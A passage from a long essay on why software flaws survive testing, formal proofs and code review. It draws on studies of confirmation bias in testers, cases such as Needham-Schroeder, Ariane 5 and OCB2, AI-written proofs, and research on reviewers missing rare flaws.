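Klayman and Ha also describe a variant of Wason's task in which people did much better. Instead of answering yes or no, the experimenters called each set of numbers DAX if it was increasing and MED if it wasn't, which left the problem logically unchanged. Participants used even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and ran positive tests on each. This suggests an easy remedy for software, which is to describe the inputs a program must refuse as a separate category, so that testers can look for examples of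 it.

### Experiments with software testers

Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, looked for the same habit in people testing programs. In two experiments, participants with different levels of expertise tested software against a specification, a written description of what the software should do. They mostly tested the functions the specification described and neglected everything else. More expertise and fuller specifications only partly reduced the bias. The participants representing advanced testers were senior undergraduates and graduate students in computer science.

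In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) also varied whether the programs contained errors. The bias appeared in every condition, and errors sometimes made it stronger. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, a review of this research, gives a ratio of about four to one between tests designed to show that the program works and tests that challenge it.

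A ratio of four to one isn't necessarily too high, because somebody has to check that a program does its ordinary job. The ratio matters if the neglected tests would have found more defects, and there is some evidence that they would. In an industrial experiment by Causevic and colleagues (2013), participants wrote fewer negative tests than positive ones, but the negative tests were more likely to detect defects.

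Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, combined an original experiment in Oulu, Finland, with three replications. The Oulu results cover 42 master's students, who designed tests for MusicFone, an application that recommends musicians and plans trips to their concerts. Half the students had 30 minutes and the other half had an hour. The researchers labelled a test consistent if it checked something the specification stated, and inconsistent if it checked something the specification left open, such as what happens when the user changes location. They scored each student with

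*z* = *c*/18 − *i*/50

where *c* and *i* are the numbers of consistent and inconsistent tests the student designed, and 18 and 50 are the numbers the researchers considered possible. A student with nine consistent and five inconsistent tests would score 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. All 42 students scored above zero, even though their lecturers had specifically encouraged them to think of inconsistent tests.

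The score is strict, because a student would need nearly three inconsistent tests for every consistent one to reach zero. A student who designed one of each would score above zero, since one in 18 is more than one in 50. The raw counts don't have this problem, and they also showed far more consistent tests than inconsistent ones.

The researchers originally listed 37 of the 50 possible inconsistent tests, and the students came up with the other 13. The students added none to the 18 consistent ones. It is possible to list everything a specification says, but even people studying this problem have no obvious point at which to stop listing what it leaves out.

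Time pressure made no detectable difference in Oulu, where each group had only 21 students. But when Salman and colleagues analysed all four experiments together, they found that time pressure significantly increased the bias. The results also differed between sites, for reasons they could not identify.

*Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias* (Calikli and Bener, 2010) measured confirmation bias in people rather than in their tests, by giving Wason's 2-4-6 task and a set of written logic problems to 36 employees of a European telecommunications company and 28 graduate students in computer engineering. Experience in developing or testing software made no difference to the scores, but skill in logical reasoning did. Developers and testers with more bias were also associated with more defective code.

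*Influence of confirmation biases of developers on software quality* (Calikli and Bener, 2013) then used such scores to predict where defects would be, with data from two companies. *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers* (Calikli and Bener, 2015) reports that predictions based on bias were about as good as predictions based on the code itself or its change history. Scores from a number puzzle probably wouldn't predict defects this well by chance. But people who are good at logic puzzles may write better code for many reasons, so the correlation doesn't show that choosing positive tests let the defects through.

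Most of the experiments that observed people designing tests used students, and Calikli and Bener's work with professionals relied on puzzles. More than 80 percent of the Oulu students had less than six months' experience of testing. MusicFone is more realistic than a classroom exercise, but the students didn't know the application and never ran their tests, so they couldn't be encouraged by finding a real bug. An experienced tester with weeks to learn a product might do considerably better, so I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

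### How a test suite preserves the bias

People usually inherit a test suite, a collection of tests that runs automatically after each change, rather than starting afresh. This makes each person's choice of tests matter more.

Leventhal and colleagues asked participants to talk aloud while testing and found that the specification drove the hypotheses participants tested. The programmer has read the same specification, and may well be the person writing the tests. If it says that children ride free and doesn't mention groups without an adult, the programmer is likely to leave that case out of both the code and the tests. The tests pass because they leave out the same case as the code. A complete specification would solve this, since a tester who confirmed every line would also check the inputs the program must refuse, but somebody would have to think of those inputs while writing it.

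Tools that copy the expected answers from the program's current output turn any flaw in that output into a requirement. Someone who later fixes the fare function and sees a test fail may conclude that the fix is wrong.

Coverage can make such a suite look finished. The test with four adults covers the whole fare function, but it would still pass if the programmer had forgotten to subtract the children, because the group has no children. Adding the test with one child would catch that mistake without raising coverage. Neither test would fail if the function let only one child per group ride free.

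Mutation testing means planting small errors like these in a program and counting how many the tests catch. It comes closer than coverage to measuring how well tests find faults, and its scores can be much lower. When researchers evaluated tests written by language models for programs in Python, Java and C++, they found a persistent gap between the two measures. Coverage is still useful for finding code that no test has run, where tests can't reveal a fault. But it records only whether a line has run, so it counted the FFmpeg line as covered after the first of its five million runs.

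It is also hard to judge how well coverage predicts the faults a suite will find, because larger suites usually have both more coverage and more chances to catch something. A fair comparison needs suites of the same size. In the fare example, replacing the test of four adults with the test of one child leaves size and coverage the same, but only the child's test catches the missing subtraction.

### Tests and reviews by AI models

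Language models learn from what people have written, including their tests, so they could easily learn the same habit. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* (Salman, Waseem and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary evidence that ChatGPT-4.0 favoured consistent tests over inconsistent ones when it designed functional tests. That model is several generations old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

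A model that can see the code can also go wrong by treating the code's output as the correct answer. If it has only a description of group tickets, it must work out what should happen to one rider with two children. If it also has the function, it can calculate −1,200 and write that down as the expected answer. Asking the model for alternative versions of a program and comparing their outputs partly avoids this problem, but versions based on a faulty program can inherit its bugs.

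Code review has a similar weakness if the description of a change tells the reviewer what to expect. "Reorganises the code, no change in behaviour" is a hypothesis, and a reviewer can confirm it by checking that ordinary inputs still give the same results. The 2010 change that made FFmpeg's old mistake exploitable was a reorganisation of this kind. The ChatGPT experiment was about test design, so it doesn't show how such descriptions affect AI reviewers. Researchers could measure this directly by giving AI reviewers the same faulty change twice, once with a neutral description and once with a claim that it is safe, and comparing how often they find the fault.

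The successes of 2026 suggest that the instruction given to a model may matter a great deal. Carlini and colleagues essentially told Claude Mythos Preview to find a security vulnerability in OpenBSD. If a model starts from the hypothesis that the code is broken, a positive test is an attempt to break it, so the usual bias would help the auditor. But Carlini and colleagues didn't compare this instruction with a neutral one, and the model's skill may explain most of the result.

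Changing the task in this way also fits what researchers know about correcting people's biases. Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, reviewed 65 papers and found little research on remedies. They note that warning people about a bias rarely works and that thorough training is expensive, so redesigning the task is an attractive alternative. Salman, Waseem and colleagues propose doing this with several AI agents working together. For example, one agent could look only for inputs that a program should refuse. But if all the agents rely on the same incomplete specification, they may still agree on the wrong answer.

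## Why do the parts that everyone trusts go unchecked?

Testers take more than the specification as given. The tests of the fare function also relied on the compiler, and the function's reviewer relied on the booking form. A trusted component is any part, input or premise that a check relies on without verifying. For example, when a model grades the answers in an AI evaluation, the grader is usually a trusted component.

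No check can do without them. A team could test its compiler, but it would need another program to run those tests and a specification to judge the results, and then it would be trusting those instead. Cost is a problem too, since nobody could afford to examine the hardware, the operating system and every caller of a function each time the function changed. So a check only ever supports a conditional claim: if the assumptions *A* hold, the system has the property *P*. Even a perfect proof of that claim guarantees only that

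Pr(*P*) ≥ Pr(*A*)

If a proof of *P* rests on ten independent assumptions, each 99 percent likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is about 90 percent. With fifty such assumptions the chance is 61 percent, and repeating the proof doesn't raise it.

Flaws also become concentrated in trusted components even when nobody is especially careless there. Suppose a program has 80 flaws in the part that a team checks and 20 in the part it trusts. If a check removes nine-tenths of the flaws in the first part, 8 remain there, and the 20 in the trusted part now make up 71 percent of the total, up from 20 percent. A second, equally effective check of the same part raises that share to 96 percent.

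### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published several protocols, or fixed sequences of messages, that let two people on a network confirm each other's identity. One of them uses public-key encryption, in which anybody can encrypt a message for Alice but only Alice can decrypt it. Apart from the steps that fetch the keys, it has three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number, encrypted for Bob.
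2. Bob returns her number together with a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have decrypted Alice's number, so when it comes back she concludes that she is talking to Bob. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice when his own number comes back.

Bob can be wrong, though. Suppose Alice starts a session with Ivan, a legitimate but dishonest user of the network. Ivan decrypts her message, re-encrypts it for Bob and sends it on, posing as Alice. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Ivan can't read the reply, but he passes it to Alice as his own, and it looks just like the reply she expects. She decrypts Bob's number and returns it to Ivan, who forwards it to Bob. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, although she never contacted him.

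Gavin Lowe published this attack in 1995, when the protocol was 17 years old. Lowe notes in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* that an incorrect proof of the protocol had appeared in print. Earlier analysis had assumed that participants were honest. The best-known method, which Burrows, Abadi and Needham published in 1989, described what trustworthy parties could reasonably believe after each message.

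Lowe dropped that assumption. He used FDR, a program that searches a model of a system for forbidden sequences of events, and added to the model an intruder who could intercept, replay and forge messages. The intruder was also an ordinary user with whom other people might start a session, which the attack needs in order to begin. Bob can prevent the attack by including his name in the second message, so that Alice notices it didn't come from Ivan.

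Lowe's analysis itself trusts some parts without checking them. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) explains that this kind of work assumes perfect encryption, because no protocol could be secure otherwise and the aim is to find attacks that bypass the encryption. Lowe also left out the messages that deliver the keys, although an older attack on the full protocol exploited them. But he mentions that attack and says it is easy to prevent, so readers know what the analysis omits.

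### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off on 4 June 1996. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to the unit that measured the rocket's movements, whose software came from Ariane 4. The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767.

The developers knew that seven such conversions could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to save computing time, because they judged that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep those values small. This was true for Ariane 4, which had been flying since 1988. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster, and the value went over the limit. The unit shut down, and its backup had already failed in the same way because it ran the same software. The calculation wasn't useful after lift-off,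 but it kept running because of a requirement for earlier Ariane rockets that was more than ten years old.

Everyone who approved the reuse relied on the old range of values. The board found that the unit's specification didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory, and that nobody had tested the unit on that trajectory. Engineers had simulated the whole flight with a software model in place of the real unit. The board also found no explanation in the code for leaving three conversions unprotected, so an outside reviewer would have had trouble noticing the assumption behind that choice.

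### Binary search

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating. To find the middle, most versions calculate (*low* + *high*) / 2. Jon Bentley proved such a version correct in *Programming Pearls*, a 1986 book that many programmers learned from. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written the version in Java's standard library, explained that his version and Bentley's contained the same error.

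A signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If *low* is 1.2 billion and *high* is 1.4 billion, their sum wraps round to about −1.69 billion, and the "middle" is at position −847,483,648. Java then stops with an error. The proof is valid for integers of unlimited size, and the difference only matters for lists of about a billion entries or more, which almost nobody had for 20 years. The Java version lasted around nine years before it broke somebody's program. Calculating *low* + (*high* − *low*) / 2 avoids the problem. A similar overflow made the "impossible" condition in OpenBSD's SACK code possible.

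### OCB2

A cipher usually encrypts short blocks, so encrypting longer messages requires a method called a mode. Phillip Rogaway published the OCB2 mode in 2004 with a proof that attackers could neither read messages nor alter them unnoticed. OCB2 became part of an international standard in 2009.

The proof relied on a theorem about one of OCB2's components. That theorem holds only if the component is used within certain restrictions, which OCB2 violates when it handles the end of a message. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker with one suitable encrypted message can forge another that the recipient will accept. Other cryptographers soon extended the attack to recover the contents of messages, and OCB2 was removed from the standard.

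The cipher and the theorem were both sound, but OCB2 did not meet the theorem's conditions, and nobody found this out for 14 years. The assumption that it did was false from the start, unlike the one behind Ariane 5's software. The people who wrote the standard and everybody who implemented OCB2 had relied on this assumption, probably because a published proof doesn't seem to need checking again.

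### Looking for bugs around a proof

These four cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show where flaws usually lie. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked more systematically. A distributed system keeps data on several computers that must agree with each other, which is hard to program. The study examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had verified them with computer-checked proofs of correctness.

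They read the code, specifications and documentation to find out what each system assumed, then formed hypotheses about how those assumptions could fail. To test them, they built a fuzzer that made the network and disk misbehave in ways that operating systems permit, for example by duplicating messages or interrupting a write. They also tried each bug they found on the other two systems, along with bugs known from systems without proofs. This produced 16 bugs:

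| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool can accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a client program could never fail |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

They had searched for protocol bugs in particular for more than eight months and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs, so this is good evidence that the proofs worked. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

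One of Chapar's bugs closely resembles the OCB2 error. The algorithm requires a reliable network, but Chapar's servers used UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived twice, it could overwrite a newer one. In Verdi, a function generated from proved code crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, because the proof didn't cover the function's memory use.

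Fonseca and colleagues also sabotaged IronFleet by changing seven lines to disable the feature that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice. The program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew the specification didn't cover this feature and that their definition of correctness didn't require it. They then added a comment to the code saying so. I think this was reasonable, because it at least told users what they could not rely on.

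Sixteen bugs in three prototypes is a small sample. The study also focused on source code and specifications, so it may understate problems elsewhere, such as in the operating system. But the faulty connecting parts were typically a few hundred lines long, and a toolkit that tested only the trusted parts, mainly where they met proved code, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a similar result from a recent attack on lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in the language Lean. The experimenter removed the proofs and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, because the agent might give up if it learned that the code was verified. More than 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in the proved code, but they did find a crash in a part that nobody had verified and a memory error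 in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the amount of memory a program requests, and if the request is close to 2⁶⁴ bytes, the sum wraps round to about 23. The same kind of overflow caused the binary search bug that Bloch explained 20 years earlier.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied proofs to ordinary software on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form. The two companies started from existing fuzz tests, each of which exercises part of a library, and Claude had to prove that no input could make the test fail.

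EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 fuzz tests and any input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, a small program that accepts only valid steps, checked the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

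This is a large improvement on fuzzing. A fuzzer finds the inputs that make the fare function divide by zero only by chance, whereas a proof attempt would get stuck on that case straight away. Working on compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler.

But the proofs are limited to what the fuzz tests cover. If a test reaches a fifth of a library, as GStreamer's did, the proof covers no more than that fifth. A fare function corrected so that it never divides by zero would pass even if it still returned −1,200. The proofs would also miss the libxml2 flaw that needs more than two gigabytes of input, because the limit is 64 megabytes.

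The proofs also assume a model of the computer in which a RISC-V processor runs Linux with a fixed amount of memory and one thread (one sequence of instructions at a time). The model doesn't cover programs that run several threads, load shared libraries as they start or encounter faulty hardware. Most phones and servers use other kinds of processor, and the same source code compiled for them is a different program. The proofs don't guarantee anything about that program, but they are still informative about it because many memory errors would appear in both versions.

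Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that nobody needs to review the proofs themselves, but that the definitions and the models of the machine are hard to check, and any mistake in them can invalidate the result. Keles therefore wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they verified.

The trusted part can at least be much smaller than the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports that AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof about the code of Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and machine definitions, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that the researchers also ran the system on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities,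 and that it correctly identified the flaws and could not verify the protocol. This shows that the specifications are strict enough to exclude those flaws, but not that they would exclude a kind of flaw nobody has thought of.

### When is past service good evidence?

Many engineers would object, with good reason, that reusing old parts is safer than writing new ones. New code brings new mistakes, and Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerable code tends to be young. The Ariane engineers also thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4, and that is a sensible general policy.

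We can use a part's record to estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. If each use has the same chance *p* of failure, the probability that the part works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So after a million ticket sales without a crash, the bus company can be fairly confident that fewer than three sales in a million will cause one.

That holds only if future sales resemble past ones. Suppose a share *q* of new uses are of a kind that never occurred before. The record doesn't limit how often those fail, so the bound becomes

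*p* ≤ (1 − *q*) × 3/*n* + *q*

If 1 percent of bookings now come through the phone app, which skips the form's check, the upper bound on the failure rate rises more than 3,000-fold, from three in a million to about one in a hundred. The function may never fail that often, but a million earlier sales can't rule it out. Those sales are still good evidence about the other 99 percent of bookings.

A change of context therefore undermines a component's track record only for the assumptions that the change affects. Ariane 5's new trajectory meant that the old range of velocities no longer applied, but it gave no reason to doubt the software's basic arithmetic. Reusing the software would have been defensible if somebody had rechecked the values that depended on the trajectory. In the case of binary search, the code and its purpose stayed the same, and the context changed only because lists grew.

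A good track record is much weaker evidence of security. An attacker chooses the input, so it doesn't matter how rare that input is in normal use. Even if millions of people had exchanged OCB2 messages without a problem, that would have been almost no evidence that the messages couldn't be forged. A good record also doesn't rule out failures that nobody notices, like the missing cents.

### Telling a checked premise from an inherited one

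For each premise, an auditor can ask what observation would have shown it to be false, and when somebody last looked for that observation under the conditions in which the system now runs. The premise has been checked if there is an observation, a date and a result. If people instead say that it has always worked, that another team handles it or that somebody published a proof, they have inherited the premise without checking it themselves.

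By this rule, the Ariane 5 team had inherited its range of velocities, because checking it required running the real unit on the new trajectory, and nobody had done that. Lowe, however, checked a premise he could easily have inherited, that the repaired protocol was safe in larger systems. FDR had found no attack on the protocol, but only for a system with one Alice and one Bob, so he proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one.

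When people disagree about whether a check covers a premise, a useful test is to make the premise false on purpose, as Fonseca and colleagues did with seven lines of IronFleet, and see whether the check fails.

Inherited premises are often true, and nobody has time to check them all. The ones to recheck first are those affected by a recent change or open to an attacker's influence. Rechecking is much easier if somebody has written the premises down. A developer who uses one of the 123 libraries can find out in a minute whether their program accepts files larger than 64 megabytes.

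## Did reviewers stop seeing the flaws, or was nobody looking?

A flaw can stay in old code through habituation, where reviewers stop noticing problems in material they have seen many times without incident, or through inattention, where hardly anyone reads the code.

The age of a flaw can't tell us which it was. Suppose each of *n* developers has a chance *r* of ever reading the faulty lines carefully, and anyone who does has a chance *q* of noticing the fault. If they work independently, the chance that they all miss it is

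(1 − *rq*)ⁿ

With 1,000 developers, the flaw survives 61 percent of the time whether *r* is one in a thousand and *q* is one half, or the other way around. We therefore need separate evidence about *r* and *q* to tell inattention from poor noticing.

### Why people miss rare things

During the Second World War, the British air force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. To imitate their work, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours, one small step a second. About a dozen times every half-hour the pointer jumped two steps, and the volunteers had to press a key. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed around 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

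Mackworth's signals vanished in an instant. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Code also stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) found that people miss rare things even when they can look for as long as they like. Their volunteers searched for a tool among other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did.

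This may be a sensible adjustment. Suppose each picture gives the viewer some amount of evidence, which varies with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0 if there is no target and *d′* if there is one. The viewer reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. If a share *p* of pictures contain a target, the threshold that produces the fewest errors overall is

threshold = *d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d′*

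With *d′* = 3, this gives:

| Pictures with a target | Best threshold | Targets missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 51% | 0.1% |

So a viewer who only wanted to be right as often as possible would miss half of the very rare targets, more than Wolfe's volunteers missed. The viewer could still tell targets from other objects just as well, but would need stronger evidence before reporting one. A code reviewer is in a similar position when a subtraction looks slightly odd and the last hundred odd-looking subtractions were all fine.

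Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by a very large 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity, *d′*, did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. Code reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback, so their thresholds may shift less than these experiments suggest.

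In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3 to 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

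Misses can be much more common when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Roughly 9 percent of changes to the Linux kernel introduce a bug that somebody later fixes, according to *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026). Only a small minority of these bugs are vulnerabilities, so a reviewer could be well practised at finding bugs and still rarely see a vulnerability.

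Psychologists have had trouble reducing this effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists failed attempts, including filming the searchers, making them wait before answering, and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. Adding known targets does help, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one version also produced more false alarms.

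Changing the instructions removed the effect completely. In an experiment described by Becker and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. People then often picked the real target, but they also picked something in every picture that had no target. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, asking people whether the item they had picked was really a target, the misses came back.

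Mind wandering is a newer alternative to the threshold account. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) interrupted 60 people after a quarter of their searches to ask whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. This finding relies on people's own reports, but it fits the common experience that reading correct code for hours is boring.

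Lapses like these could protect a flaw for 20 years only if different readers tended to lapse in the same place. *Errors in visual search* reports that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random. If each reader independently has a 30 percent chance of missing a flaw, the chance that five in a row miss it is about one in 400. Random lapses can therefore explain why one reviewer missed a flaw, but not how it survived many careful readings. People miss targets more consistently when the targets are harder to see or when everyone shares an idea of what to look for.

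### Looking straight at it

Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for small nodules in lung scans. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists didn't report seeing it, though an eye tracker showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

Ignoring a gorilla in a scan does no harm, but radiologists can also miss things that matter medically. Lauren Williams and colleagues (2021) found that about two-thirds of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass in the same scan. When they asked another group to report a wider range of abnormalities, hardly anyone missed the mass. Evidence of this kind is still thin, since the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found only five papers on the subject in radiology.

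Expertise doesn't necessarily keep people from overlooking things. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when the gorilla was large. They attribute this to skill, because experts learn to filter out what is irrelevant to their task. A code reviewer whose task is to confirm that a change works may likewise learn to filter out what seems irrelevant to that.

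Automated aids can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999), students in a simulated cockpit watched a set of gauges, and some also had a computer that warned them when something needed a response. Students with the computer responded to 59 percent of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. A clean report from a fuzzer might make a code reviewer less careful in the same way, though reading code is very different from watching gauges.

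### Experiments with code reviewers

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The code didn't check something the user entered. In the version 80 reviewers saw, this allowed SQL injection, a well-known weakness that lets users type database commands into a form. In the version the other 66 saw, users could benefit from entering a negative number, much as the bus company's customer does by booking one rider and two children.

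After the first review, Braz and colleagues warned the people who had missed the vulnerability that the code contained one, without telling them what or where it was, and asked them to look again:

| | SQL injection | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

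Some of those who needed the warning said they had been checking whether the code was correct and hadn't been thinking about security. So expectations matter, although a few people might have found the flaw on a second reading even without a warning, which the study didn't test. But 60 of the 80 people who missed the flaw the first time missed it again, even though the code was short and they knew it was vulnerable. Several said they lacked the knowledge to find it, and others had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

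People who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the vulnerability in the first review. If reviewing dulled people's attention, we might expect the reverse. This is only a correlation, and skilled reviewers may get more code to review.

An existing comment can work as a milder kind of warning. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) summarises an experiment in which Spadini and colleagues showed reviewers a colleague's comment about one bug. The comment reminded reviewers of a type of bug they didn't usually look for, and they found other types just as well. The researchers had expected them to look for more bugs of that type and overlook the rest.

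Fregnan and colleagues tested whether the order of files affects which bugs reviewers find. They asked 106 people to review five files, with one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped those two files for some participants. One bug denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, because the code checked for "greater than 2" instead of "2 or more". The odds that a reviewer found this bug were 64 percent lower when its file came last. If half of reviewers would find it in the first file, only about a quarter would find it in the last. The other bug was a missing instruction that led to the wrong shipping charge, and its position made no difference.

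The effect looks smaller in real projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 proposed changes on GitHub. Of the files that reviewers saw first, 56.7 percent were later part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5 percent of files in thirtieth place. This measure is crude, since it counts more than half of all files as flawed. The clearer result is that each additional file in a change lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7 percent, so a file in a change of 20 files has roughly a quarter of the odds of one in a change of five. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix later, perhaps because reviewers comment most on difficult code.

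None of these studies follows the same reviewers over years. Each experiment measured people in a single sitting, and the GitHub data tracks files. Habituation is a change in one person over time, so the case for it in code review still rests on analogies with radar, luggage and mammograms. The experiments better support the simpler idea that reviewers miss what they aren't looking for.

They also give a rough value for *q*. If 21 percent of careful readers notice an unchecked negative number, ten independent readers will all miss it about 9 percent of the time, and 20 readers less than 1 percent. A flaw of that difficulty could hardly last for decades in code that many people read closely. When a flaw does last that long, either few people read the code closely, or the flaw was much harder to notice, or the readers tended to miss the same things. The OpenBSD flaw was certainly harder to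 notice, since it depended on a combination of a missing check, an empty list and numbers that wrap round to zero, whereas Braz and colleagues showed their reviewers everything they needed on the screen.

### Who was reading?

In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people test and develop a program, somebody will soon notice almost any problem, and somebody will find the fix obvious. He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. The claim is plausible for bugs that interfere with people's work, but less so for vulnerabilities, which ordinary use seldom exposes.

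Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams (2009) tested the law on the Linux kernel in a version of Red Hat's operating system. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as files that fewer had changed. This may not contradict Raymond, because large, complicated and important files attract both more developers and more people looking for vulnerabilities. Also, the developers they counted had edited a file but may have read only the few lines they needed.

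Other evidence on the value of more review is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite several studies that link more review to better security, including one of more than 3,000 open-source projects, but also a study of the Chromium browser that found the opposite. They also cite an estimate that only about 1 percent of Chromium's review comments concern possible security flaws. Many reviewers may read a line of code without any of them asking how an attacker could use it.

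The way developers organise review makes this worse for old code. Fregnan and colleagues describe modern code review as change-based, meaning that tools show reviewers the lines someone wants to change. Once a team accepts a line, reviewers won't be shown it again unless someone edits it or the code next to it. A line that never changes may therefore be read only once in twenty years, even if the team reviews diligently throughout.

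Developers have good reasons not to revisit old code. Rewriting working code may break something, and whoever rewrote it will get the blame. Reading it without changing anything usually turns up nothing, and few employers reward that. The effect of rarity on individuals may have a counterpart here, because people who rarely find flaws in old code will reasonably spend their time elsewhere, so a low *q* can lead to a low *r*.

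Some code has nobody assigned to maintain it. The EDK II package had no designated maintainer in the flaw's last years. When researchers disclosed the Heartbleed vulnerability in 2014, only one person worked full time on OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet's encrypted traffic depended on.

Qu looked for the same pattern across the Linux kernel. Bugs in the drivers for CAN, a network used in cars and industrial machinery, lasted 4.2 years on average. Bugs in Intel's graphics driver, which has active maintainers and dedicated fuzzing, lasted about 1.4 years. Qu attributes the gap to differences in attention. But the parts with the longest-lived bugs also include the ext4 file system (3.7 years) and the code for IPv4, the internet's original addressing system (3.4 years). Both are well known, but they are also old, and their age may be enough to explain the long lifetimes.

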